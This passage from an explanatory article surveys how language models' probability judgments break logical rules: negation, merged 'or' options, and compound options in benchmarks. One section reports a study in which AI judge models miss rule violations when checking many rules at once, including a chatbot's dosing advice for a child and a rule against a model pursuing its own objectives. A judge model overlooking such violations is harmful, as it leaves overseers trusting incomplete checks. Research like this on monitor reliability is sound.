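Even a perfectly coherent model can contradict itself when its answers are sampled. Suppose it gives the three options of the original item probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the two options of the merged item, which combines the first two, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Independent samples at temperature 1 then contradict each other in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). The *noise floor* is the violation score that a perfectly consistent model would get from this kind of randomness, and an evaluator has to repeat identical calls to estimate it.

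The variation can be large in small models. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question ten times, using MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge benchmark with four options per question. They counted an answer as stable if the model gave it at least nine times. The table shows the share of questions with a stable answer for three of the models.

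| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

Accuracy doesn't reveal this instability. At temperature 0.3, 21% of Llama-3-8B-instruct's answers were unstable, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points across the ten runs because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

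Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the answer still changed between right and wrong across repeated runs in 0.2–4.9% of cases, even though the model always took the most probable token.

Current frontier models' answers also vary, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 544 elementary prompts in 136 families of four, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026. Each family contains a seed prompt and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it gives four right answers to each prompt, 16 in all, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The top five models were right on 96–98% of single attempts but passed only 85.8% of families on average.

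That drop reflects more than variation between repeats, because a model can also fail a family by getting one variant wrong every time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and passed 92.4% of families. If its errors were independent, it would have passed only about 70%, so they must cluster on particular prompts or families. The benchmark also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, since Kelly and colleagues kept only seed prompts on which at least one of five earlier models made an error in four attempts.

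For probabilities, Li and colleagues estimate the noise floor of the negation error from two identical calls per question. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two probabilities for "X", and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are those for "not X", then

noise floor = average of |(*s*₁ − *s*₂) + (*n*₁ − *n*₂)| / √2

For a coherent model, *s* + *n* − 1 would be zero without noise, so any deviation is noise. Subtracting the second calls' value from the first calls' value removes any constant part, including a real violation, and leaves only the difference in noise. This difference is √2 times as spread out as the noise in a single value, so the formula divides by √2. The correction is exact if the noise is independent and normally distributed. For example, if a model gives "X" 0.72 and then 0.70, and "not X" 0.35 and then 0.34, its negation error is 0.07 on the first calls and 0.04 on the second, so this pair contributes 0.03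 / √2, or about 0.02.

Jev's noise floor was 0.013 and its mean negation error was 0.064, so noise explains little of the error. Averaging the repeated calls before scoring is a better way to correct for noise than subtracting the noise floor from the error, because averages of absolute values aren't additive. When Li and colleagues averaged the calls first, Jev's error fell only from 0.064 to 0.063.

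The same method works for the partition violation. In each of the two runs, the evaluator calculates how far each option in the regrouped question deviates from the sum it should have received. For each option, the evaluator then subtracts the second run's deviation from the first run's and divides by √2. The floor is half the sum of the absolute values of these results.

Repeating identical calls does not measure every kind of noise. If the evaluator asks the original item with its options in several orders but each regrouped question in only one, the model's sensitivity to order adds to the measured violation. Noh and colleagues trained a version of d3-lite that had a partition violation of 5.8 points. They estimate that a perfectly additive model with the same sensitivity to order would still have a violation of 2.4 points.

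Rewording a question can affect whether a model answers correctly more than asking it again in the same words. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* tested four models on seven equivalent wordings of each question. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, one of two answers sampled from Qwen-3 8B was right and the other wrong in 6.6% of cases when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it differed. Negating a question also changes its wording, so part of the measured violation may be unrelated to negation. An evaluator can estimate that part by also asking a plain paraphrase of the original question, a control that Li and colleagues' study lacks.

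### Why each question needs its own call

If a model can see its earlier answers, they can influence its later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested this in 22 open models by writing "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's own answer to one question, such as "Is chess a sport?". The model then answered another question about the same subject, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Changing the single token between "Yes" and "No" shifted the odds of the second answer, towards the first answer for some pairs of questions and away from it for others.

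A shared conversation can therefore remove conflicts between a model's answers or create new ones. Asking each question in a separate call avoids both problems, though some systems may not need this. When Li and colleagues sent Jev ten related questions in one request, its answers shifted by 0.0116 on average, about as much as between two identical requests (0.0118). An evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves within a conversation should test that as a separate condition.

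### Traps in comparing models

Multiplying the odds by a given factor changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. A factor of 1.5 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.60, but raises 0.98 only to about 0.987. A confident model can therefore have a lower negation error than a less confident one that shifts its odds by the same factor. If the confident model reverses its answer, however, its error can approach 1.

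Li and colleagues dealt with this by comparing Jev and Qwen3.8-27B only on pairs where their probabilities for "X" were within 0.10 of each other. The gap between the two models stayed the same, so confidence didn't explain it. They also measured errors in log-odds, but that score depends heavily on how the evaluator treats probabilities near 0 and 1, so matching is the safer check. The log-odds gap was 1.74 when they limited probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, and 1.24 when they limited them to between 0.05 and 0.95. Noh and colleagues instead grouped items by the model's highest probability and compared models within each group.

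Some checks are also easy to pass without understanding the question. The table shows how three mindless ways of answering would do on an item with options A, B and C.

| Way of answering | Reordering | Merging A and B | "X" and "not X" | Yes/no question for each option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every listed answer | Always passes | Partition violation of 0.17 | Error of 0 | Yeses sum to 1.5 |
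| Always the first option, always "yes" | Fails if another option comes first | Passes if "A or B" comes first | Always fails | Always fails |
| Picking at random | Passes 1 time in 3 | Passes 1 time in 2 | Passes 1 time in 2 | Exactly one "yes" 3 times in 8 |

No row passes every check, which is a reason to use several. The second row also shows why an evaluator should shuffle the options of the merged item, since a model that always picks the first option would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

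### Choosing a readout, a score and a sample size

1. Use the readout that the application will use. If there is no application yet, take a decision model's own output, the first-token probabilities of a model that answers directly, or the written letter of a model that reasons first. Repeat part of the test with a second readout.
2. For merged options, report the partition violation and the average additivity error. For negation, report the mean absolute error, the signed average and the same-side rate. If the model returns only letters, report the contradiction rate and the rate that random picking would give. State the pass condition of any set-level score.
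3. Send every question in its own call, at least twice, with the options in several orders, and estimate the noise floor. Repeats can be cheap. Li and colleagues' 3,360 calls to Jev cost less than eight US cents.
4. Choose the number of question sets from the precision required. For a contradiction rate near 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points with 100 sets, 4 points with 400 and 2 points with 1,600. Repeated calls to the same sets don't replace new sets.
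5. Calculate the margin of error by resampling whole sets, because answers within a set are related. For Humanity's First Exam, the researchers redrew the families 10,000 times, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.
6. To compare two models, give both the same sets, match them on confidence and report accuracy next to the consistency scores.

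## Testing options merged with "or"

On the guitar question, d3-lite gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98 but "upper left or bottom right" only 0.31. This is an extreme case of a common error. Noh and colleagues tested d3-lite on 3,427 merged options. On average, a merged option's probability was 11.5 percentage points below the sum of its members' probabilities. In 31% of cases, it was at least 5 points below the probability of its most probable member on its own.

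### Merged options in questions about images

The merged options come from 1,050 items in seven benchmarks of questions about photographs, charts, web pages and other images. Each item has three to six options. A program made three new versions of each item without using the answer key. In two of them, it joined two randomly chosen options with "or". In the third, it split the whole list at random into groups and joined the options within each group. One item has the question "How many curtains are in the image?" and the options "2", "0", "3" and "1". Its first new version has the options "3", "2 or 1" and "0", the second has "0", "3 or 1" and "2", and the third has "0 or 3" and "2 or 1".

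The shortfall differed little by whether d3-lite answered the original item correctly, averaging 11.0 points on items it got right and 12.2 points on the others. It also matters in practice because, in 18.6% of cases, a program that accepts any option with a probability above 0.5 will make a different decision about a merged option from the one implied by the original item.

Larger models in the d3 family make the same error, but it is smallest in the largest model. The average shortfall was 11.5 points for d3-lite, which has 0.85 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It was 9.0 points at 2.2 billion, 9.3 at 4.5 billion, 8.7 at 8.4 billion and 5.4 at 26 billion. The partition violation, in which positive and negative errors can't cancel, was no lower at 8.4 billion (15.0 points) than at 0.85 billion (14.8). Only one model had more than 8.4 billion parameters, so it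 is hard to say whether a still larger one would be close to additive.

d3-lite's sensitivity to the order of the options explains only a small part of its partition violation. A perfectly additive model with the same sensitivity would have a violation of 3.3 points, not 14.8. The word "or" isn't the cause either, since the violation stayed between 14.1 and 15.1 points when Noh and colleagues used "one of", "either" or "any of the following", and rose to 17.9 with a slash. When they replaced the picture with a blank one, the violation was still 12.6 points, so the error seems to come mainly from how the model handles the list of options, and less from how it reads the picture.

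Noh and colleagues also tested three Qwen3-VL models, which write text about images, using the probabilities the models assigned to the option letters. Between 23% and 31% of merged options were at least 5 points less probable than their most probable member. The models' partition violations, 21.7 to 23.8 points, were larger than d3-lite's, but reordering the options changed the probabilities by about as much, so the violations are weak evidence about the effect of merging.

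### Averaging instead of adding

A merged option's probability is closer to the value expected from averaging its members than to their sum. Noh and colleagues compare the two using each option's *strength*, which is its probability divided by the combined probability of the options outside the merge. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, and an evaluator merges A and B. C and D have a combined probability of 0.50, so A has a strength of 0.8 and B has a strength of 0.2.

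If the merged option's strength is the sum, 1.0, its probability is 0.50, the same as C and D together, as additivity requires. If its strength is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, its probability is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. That is less than A had as a separate option, so averaging can explain why joining a probable option to an improbable one lowers its probability.

The table shows four such predictions for this example and how far each typically was from the strengths two of the models gave. An error factor of 3 means the prediction was typically too high or too low by a factor of 3.

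| Predicted strength of "A or B" | Probability in the example | Error factor, d3-lite | Error factor, d3-flash (8.4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the members | 0.50 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Stronger member | 0.44 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.33 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 0.29 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The sum was the worst prediction at all four model sizes for which Noh and colleagues report this comparison. Even the best prediction was far from exact, so averaging only roughly describes what the models do.

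The way a decision model computes probabilities may explain this. Softmax makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If the score of "A or B" is halfway between those of A and B, and the other scores don't change, its strength is exactly the geometric mean of theirs. A model might give it such a score if it rates how well an option's text fits the picture, because half of the text fits well and half fits badly. Additivity would require a higher score than either A or B has. The predictions are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

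The instruction to reply with the code of "the best option" may also contribute, since it may lead the d3 models to favor specific answers over more probable ones. But that can't explain the guitar question, where d3-lite switched to "center", a position it had given a probability of at most 0.02.

### The closest tests on text models

All these results come from models that answer questions about images. The closest tests on text differ from Noh and colleagues' tests in how they describe the larger event or ask about it.

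In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) tested Jev and Laya, a small open decision model, on 2,500 short texts. In one of the three datasets, a model can sort a customer's message into one of 150 specific requests or one of ten broad categories, each covering 15 of those requests. The probability of a category should equal the sum of the probabilities of its 15 requests. Across the datasets, Jev's average partition violation ranged from 0.219 to 0.349, and Laya's ranged from 0.424 to 0.689.

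These values are higher than d3-lite's 0.148, partly because of the category names. For the message "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev gave the request "pay bill" a probability of 1.00. The dataset places that request under "banking", but Jev gave "banking" 0 and chose "utility" instead. That is a reasonable reading of the word, and listing each category's requests with "or" would have avoided the problem. For Laya, just reordering the specific requests changed the probabilities by about 0.5 on average. The partition violation has no sign, so Joy's results don't show whether broad categories tend to get too much or too little probability.

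Li and colleagues did use "or", in yes/no questions about 160 items. In 100 items, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). In the other 60, it reads passages from a medical study and decides whether they support answering the research question yes ("affirmative"), no ("negative") or maybe ("inconclusive"). Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item. For each label, the researchers asked three questions, shown here for "neutral":

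- "Is it true that the label is neutral?"
- "Is it true that the label is not neutral?"
- "Is it true that the label is either entailment or contradiction?"

Each item also has a choice question, "Which label applies?", for a total of ten questions. They asked Jev and Qwen3.8-27B all ten, using first-token probabilities for Qwen3.8-27B. They also had Qwen3.8-27B write its probabilities as numbers, but only for the first two kinds of question.

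The table shows the average size of the error for each relation, where X, Y and Z are the three labels.

| Relation | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, first-token | Qwen3.8-27B, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X" and "not X" sum to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| "X" and "Y or Z" sum to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 | not asked |
| "X", "Y" and "Z" sum to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 | not reported |
| "Y or Z" equals "Y" plus "Z" | 0.138 | 0.158 | not asked |
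| "Y or Z" equals "not X" | 0.060 | 0.106 | not asked |
| Yes/no probability equals choice probability | 0.091 | 0.131 | not asked |

Both models gave "Y or Z" a lower probability than the sum of their probabilities for "Y" and "Z", by an average of 0.137 for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B's smaller shortfall is misleading evidence that it is more additive, as the averages for each kind of question show. Since exactly one label applies, a coherent model's probabilities for the three single labels must average one third, and its probabilities for the other two kinds of question must average two thirds.

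| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, first-token | Qwen3.8-27B, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is X" | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| "is not X" | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| "is either Y or Z" | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

About two thirds of Jev's shortfall comes from single-label probabilities that are too high, and the rest from merged-label probabilities that are too low. Its three single-label probabilities sum to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items, so a program shouldn't treat them as one distribution. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities are too low for every kind of question. Its average shortfall is small only because the single-label probabilities, which sum to 0.71, are also too low. An evaluator who reports an additivity error should therefore also report these averages where the options allow it.

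In this test, the models rarely rated "Y or Z" as less probable than "Y" or "Z" alone. Li and colleagues checked whether "Y or Z" and "not X" were each rated at least as probable as "Y" and "Z" alone. The rating fell short by more than 5 points in 8.4% of these checks for Jev and 14.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. These rates are only loosely comparable to d3-lite's 31%, because a merged option in a list competes with the other options, whereas here the models judged each statement separately. It is not known whether text models would do as badly as d3-lite with merged options in a list.

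The two models differ more clearly on negation. Judged by first-token probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both "the label is X" and "the label is not X" (probabilities below 0.5) in 196 of 480 pairs. For "entailment", its average probabilities were 0.11 for the statement and 0.42 for its negation. Jev rejected both statements in only one pair but accepted both in 31. With stated probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B accepted both in 47 pairs and rejected both in 10. These stated answers were inconsistent by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev, but the inconsistencies in those pairs were much larger than Jev's.

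Excluding "not contradiction" and "not negative", the two confusing double negatives, raises Qwen3.8-27B's first-token error from 0.293 to 0.385, so double negatives don't explain its result. Its probabilities are even lower for "either Y or Z", which describes the same event without the word "not", so the problem isn't limited to that word.

Jev's negation errors are largest when its probability for "X" is near one half. They averaged 0.142 when that probability was within 0.2 of one half, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token error was almost the same in both groups, at 0.296 and 0.272. Low confidence can therefore warn of incoherence in Jev's answers but not in Qwen3.8-27B's.

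Li and colleagues tested only Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode turned off. They cite another study in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly, so their results shouldn't be generalized to all language models.

### Comparison with human judgment

People also give an event less probability than the sum of its parts, a pattern called *subadditivity*. In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained it with *support theory*, which holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain *support*, the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is A's share of the total support:

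judged probability of A = support(A) / (support(A) + support(B))

The theory makes three predictions that researchers can test on models. First, the judged probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1, because the two shares always do. Second, the probabilities judged separately for three or more exclusive and exhaustive possibilities sum to more than 1. When someone judges one possibility, they lump the others together as "something else", which brings less to mind than a list would. Third, listing the parts of an event raises its judged probability, an effect called *unpacking*. For example, people should give a higher probability to "the flight is late because of weather, a technical fault or something else" than to "the flight is late".

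Jev roughly fits the first two predictions. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation nearly sum to 1, and its three single-label probabilities sum to more than 1. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities fit neither prediction. Some language models fit the first prediction better than people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), the probabilities that models assigned to opposite words, such as "likely" and "unlikely", consistently summed to closer to 100% than people's did.

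Li and colleagues found that "not X" got a higher probability than "either Y or Z", by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen3.8-27B. This is the opposite of unpacking, in which "either Y or Z" would get the higher probability because it lists the options that "not X" leaves implicit.

The d3 models are subadditive, but support theory doesn't explain their errors well. A merged option such as "upper left or bottom right" names both of its members, so neither can be overlooked. In the 1994 version of the theory, an option that lists its members has their full combined support. A 1997 revision by Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky allows such an option to have less.

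Another explanation is that people and models shift every probability estimate towards one half. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as whether a random day in England would be rainy or cold. The models' answers broke the rules of probability in the same directions as people's. The models gave "A or B" a lower probability than the sum of its two exclusive parts, "A" and "B and not A". The errors were smaller in the larger models.

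Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the *Bayesian sampler*, a model of human judgment. On this account, a person imagines *N* cases, counts how often the event occurs, and then adds β imaginary cases in which it occurs and β in which it doesn't. If the event's underlying probability is θ, the average judgment is

(*N*θ + β) / (*N* + 2β)

With *N* = 10 and β = 1, underlying probabilities of 0.30 for "A", 0.20 for "B and not A" and 0.50 for "A or B" become 0.33, 0.25 and 0.50. The two parts sum to 0.58, which exceeds the 0.50 for "A or B" even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. This happens because the sum includes the upward pull twice, while "A or B" includes it only once.

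Jev's averages partly fit this account. A pull towards one half would raise a probability of one third and lower a probability of two thirds by the same amount. On average, Jev's single-label probabilities are 0.047 too high and its "or" probabilities are 0.043 too low. However, the pull should also make its "not" probabilities too low, and they aren't.

Pulling probabilities towards the same value can't explain why d3-lite so often rates "A or B" well below A, because it brings the two probabilities closer together but never reverses their order. A pull towards equal shares of the list can't reverse the order either, because the merged item has fewer options, so each equal share is larger. Averaging the probabilities of A and B can reverse it, so averaging is the better explanation for these cases.

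### Checking one rule and checking many

When a company asks whether a chatbot's reply breaks any of its rules, it is asking whether the reply breaks rule 1, or rule 2, or rule 3, and so on. The answer is yes if the reply breaks even one rule. Because a reply can break several rules at once, the probability that it breaks any of them need not equal the sum of the probabilities for each rule.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested this on *judge models*, language models that assess other models' replies. They used 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, and 500 exchanges between a user and a chatbot. The six judges were Olmo-3-32B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each judge assessed every exchange against all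 the rules together in one call and against each rule in a separate call, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". The researchers made every call five times.

The verdict on the set should be "yes" if any separate verdict is "yes", "unsure" if none is "yes" but at least one is "unsure", and otherwise "no". Liao and colleagues call any other result *multi-rule inconsistency*. In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot called it generally safe for short-term use, gave a dose and said it would probably try it. Liao and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

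Inconsistency grew with the number of rules in the set. The researchers drew ten random selections of rules for each set size. The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of exchanges when the set had two rules and 40–80% when it had all 57.

Liao and colleagues also had the judges write down a verdict on every rule before judging the set, all in one call. The verdict on the set almost always followed from that list, so the judges could combine their verdicts. The verdicts on individual rules did change, though, and were usually more lenient when the judge saw the other rules as well.

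Chance errors could explain part of why inconsistency grows with set size. Suppose a judge that checks each rule in a separate call wrongly answers "yes" 1% of the time, and that these errors are independent. At least one false "yes" will then occur in 2% of exchanges with two rules and 44% with 57 rules. Each of these exchanges counts as inconsistent if the judge correctly finds no violation when it sees the whole set.

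Comparing each rule with itself avoids this problem. Liao and colleagues compared how often a judge found each rule broken when the judge was given that rule alone and when it was given the whole set. Depending on the judge, the rate differed significantly for 65–79% of the rules, and it was almost always lower with the whole set. Many of the largest drops were for style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational", but all six judges were also more lenient on a rule that forbids a model from pursuing its own objectives.

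Some of this leniency may be reasonable, because a rule's meaning can depend on the other rules. A long reply may seem to break "Be concise and conversational" until the judge also reads "Be thorough but efficient". Courts likewise read each provision of a law in light of the whole text. When the other rules change a rule's meaning, the two questions are about different things, so different answers don't contradict each other.

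Liao and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a version that ranks the rules and states which override others. Inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and didn't change significantly for one. They then counted missed violations only for the highest-ranked rules, which neither users nor developers can override. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of exchanges.

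## Testing compound options and multiple correct answers

A merged option joins answers with "or", but an evaluator can also build options with "and", "neither/nor" or "not". An option built this way is a *compound option*, and the simpler answers in it are its *atomic answers*. Most tests of compound options compare the model's choice with an answer key. A wrong choice can mean that the model misjudged an atomic answer, or that it judged them all correctly but combined them incorrectly. Only the second error is a logical inconsistency, so an evaluator has to distinguish it from the first.

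### Deriving the key from atomic answers

To build an item, an evaluator lists some atomic answers to a question and marks each as true or false. A truth table then determines whether each compound option is true or false.

| A | B | "A and B" | "A or B" | "neither A nor B" | "not A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| true | false | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
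| false | true | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| false | false | wrong | wrong | right | right |

Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, used this method to turn everyday questions into items with compound options. In one item, the question is where people throw confetti from rooftops. "Festive parades" and "public events" are true, while "business functions", "isolated parks" and "indoor gatherings" are false. The model sees four options:

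- "neither festive parades nor isolated parks"
- "neither public events nor business functions"
- "neither public events nor isolated parks"
- "neither indoor gatherings nor isolated parks"

Only the last option is right, because each of the others contains a true answer.

Every question in the benchmark has three true and four false atomic answers, which form 21 pairs. Three of the pairs are correct when joined by "and", 15 when joined by "or" and 6 when joined by "neither/nor". For each item, a program picks one correct pair and three incorrect ones.

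Options joined by "and" are useful only if the atomic answers can be true together. With mutually exclusive answers, such as the positions of the guitar, an evaluator can use "or", "not", "neither/nor" and "only" instead.

### Checking that the form doesn't reveal the answer

A model can sometimes find the right compound option without understanding the question. Another item from the benchmark asks what horses do to get energy, and the options are "graze on pasture or rest in stables", "play in fields or nibble on flowers", "play in fields or rest in stables" and "nibble on flowers or rest in stables". Exactly one option is right. "Rest in stables" appears in three options, so if it were true, three options would be right. "Play in fields" and "nibble on flowers" each appear in two, so they are ruled out too. Only "graze on pasture" can be true, so the first option is right.

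In *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026), Junias and Pacheco used a program to find items that can be answered without knowing what the atomic answers mean. The program tries every combination of true and false for the atomic answers, keeps the combinations that make exactly one option right, and flags the item if the same option is right in all of them. It flagged 43 of 1,000 test items (4.3%), but 42 of the 43 were among the 250 items in which every option uses "or", which is 17% of that group.

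The program misses clues that rule out some options but leave more than one. If an "or" item has only one right option, a true atomic answer can appear only in that option. A model can therefore rule out any option whose two atomic answers both appear in other options. An evaluator should count the options that remain and compare the model's score with the score expected from guessing among them.

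Wording can give answers away too, particularly if a language model wrote the true and false answers in slightly different styles. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models scored above chance on standard benchmarks when they saw only the options. Running a compound test without its questions is an easy way to measure this effect. If the model still scores well above chance, the options contain clues.

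### "Both X and Y are correct"

*MMLU-Pro+* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi, 2024), an early benchmark of this kind, took 12,032 exam-style questions with up to ten options each and added an option of the form "Both X and Y are correct" to 7,871 of them. In 3,718 cases, both of the answers it named were right, because GPT-4o had written a second right answer. In 2,124 cases only one was right, and in 2,029 cases both were wrong. Six models from 2024 scored 53–68% on the new benchmark, at least 7.5 percentage points lower than on the original questions, and all six did worst on the items where both answers were right.

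The *shortcut selection ratio* is the share of those items on which a model kept the single answer it had chosen before the change. The researchers calculate it separately for wrong and right earlier answers. They read a high ratio as a sign that the model sticks to its first choice without reconsidering.

This reading is doubtful when the earlier answer was right. In one item, the question is which number multiplied by 4 equals 36, and the options include "9", "36/4" and "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct". All three are true. A model that picks "9" has failed to choose the most complete answer but hasn't contradicted itself. Later benchmarks avoid the problem by making every option compound and exactly one correct, or by telling the model to select every correct option.

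### "And", "or" and "neither/nor" in everyday questions

LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA, published in January 2026, makes every option compound. Junias and Pacheco took 5,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, an older benchmark of everyday knowledge, and had GPT-4o-mini write and filter the atomic answers that the options combine. They dropped one question, and a program made four items from each of the rest. In three of the items, all the options use the same operator ("and", "or" or "neither/nor"), and the fourth mixes operators. Two annotators then checked the atomic answers for 250 of the 500 test questions.

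The table gives results for the questions that people checked. The models' scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four answer letters, and here they differ from accuracy by at most about a point. The prompts for the untrained models included no worked examples.

| | "neither/nor" | mixed | "or" | "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 13.1 | 41.8 | 62.2 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9 | 53.2 | 68.9 | 79.6 |
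| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 13.4 | 53.0 | 70.9 | 80.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 23.5 | 60.9 | 76.7 | 84.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 39.6 | 61.8 | 70.1 | 82.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, fine-tuned | 84.8 | 82.4 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| Flan-T5-base, fine-tuned | 89.2 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 89.5 | 91.5 | 94.4 | 93.6 |
| People, accuracy on 10 items each | 70 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Accuracy of the answer key | 73.6 | 88.4 | 96.4 | 89.2 |

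On "neither/nor", most of the untrained models scored about half the 25% that random guessing would give. With 250 items, chance can't explain such a low score. A model that couldn't tell plausible atomic answers from implausible ones would score near 25%, as DeBERTa did before fine-tuning (27%). To score 13%, a model has to tell them apart but favor options that name the plausible ones. Ignoring "neither" and "nor" would have this effect. In the confetti item, the most plausible places are all in the three wrong options, so a model that picked the most plausible pair would never choose the right one. LLaMA-3.1-8B made this mistake when it was asked where to buy a glass of wine and chose "neither licensed restaurant nor home kitchen".

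The same habit would produce high scores on "and" and "or" items even if a model ignored the operators. The right option is the most plausible pair in an "and" item and the only one containing a plausible answer in an "or" item. Junias and Pacheco conclude that models handle "and" reasonably well and "or" moderately well, but these scores are weak evidence that the models respond to the operators at all. The mixed items are a better test, because the same pair of answers can be wrong with "and" and right with "or". No untrained model scored above 62 on them.

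Unfamiliar wording may also lower the "neither/nor" scores. "Neither a public park nor a home kitchen" is a strange reply to "Where do you buy a glass of wine?", and models might favor options that name a place. The zero-shot prompt's only instruction was to select "the correct option", but adding three worked examples lowered the scores, from 13.4 to 10.7 for LLaMA-3.3-70B and from 13.1 to 6.1 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. In their later paper, Junias and Pacheco also had models reason before answering, and LLaMA-3.3-70B still reached only 23.2. A useful control would be to ask models which of four full statements is true, with options such as "People buy wine in neither public parks nor home kitchens".

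### Separating knowledge from combining

Junias and Pacheco split the task into parts for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The model judged 79% of the atomic answers correctly when given them one at a time. The table shows its accuracy on four versions of the task.

| Version of the task | "and" | "or" | "neither/nor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses among four compound options | 72.0 | 62.2 | 13.9 |
| The model learns which atomic answers are true and decides whether the compound option is right | 69.2 | 51.6 | 58.8 |
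| The model judges atomic answers, and a program checks whether these judgments make the right option true | 74.8 | 90.8 | 71.2 |
| The model judges atomic answers, and a program chooses among the four options | 68.4 | 95.6 | 46.8 |

When a program did the combining, accuracy on "neither/nor" rose from 13.9% to 46.8%. The model therefore had much of the knowledge it needed but didn't use it properly when it read the compound options. (A solver that makes the judgments fit together raises macro-F1 to 77, as the later paper shows.)

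The second row suggests that the model has trouble with the operators themselves. Even when it knew which atomic answers were true, it got only 52–69% of the yes/no decisions right. It did worse on "or" than on "neither/nor", so a poor grasp of "neither/nor" can't alone explain why the full task is so much harder with "neither/nor". The extra difficulty makes sense if the model mostly picks plausible pairs, because this habit doesn't hurt accuracy with "or" but leads to wrong answers with "neither/nor".

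Accuracy on "neither/nor" drops from 71.2% to 46.8% when the program has to choose among all four options. Junias and Pacheco therefore attribute part of the difficulty to competition from the wrong options, but neither version shows the model the compound options. Accuracy drops because more of the model's atomic judgments have to be right. The program can identify the right option for certain only if the model rejects both atomic answers in that option and accepts at least one in each of the other three.

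### How far to trust the key and the human scores

The benchmark's answer key is least reliable for "neither/nor" items, where the models also do worst. Annotators sometimes disagreed with GPT-4o-mini's labels for the atomic answers, and this changed whether some compound options were correct. The key was right for only 73.6% of "neither/nor" items, since one mislabeled answer can make the key wrong for such an option. A perfect model might therefore score only about 74%. These errors don't explain scores of 13%, though, because a wrong key would push a good model's score towards chance, not below it.

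Fine-tuned models scored 85–90 on these items. Junias and Pacheco take this as evidence that the task is learnable and that the failures of models without fine-tuning are not an artifact of the data. But the fine-tuned models agreed with the answer key more often than people's considered judgments did, so they probably learned, at least in part, which answers GPT-4o-mini tends to label as true. Junias and Pacheco did not test whether the training helped with any other kind of question.

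The human comparison rests on even less data. People answered 7 of 10 "neither/nor" items correctly, which is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. They clearly did better than LLaMA-3.3-70B, but this result doesn't establish that people do better than Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. People also got only 7 of 10 "or" items right. One reason may be that "He might go to local events or empty parks" normally suggests that both are possible, whereas the answer key requires only one to be possible.

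### Scoring items with several right options

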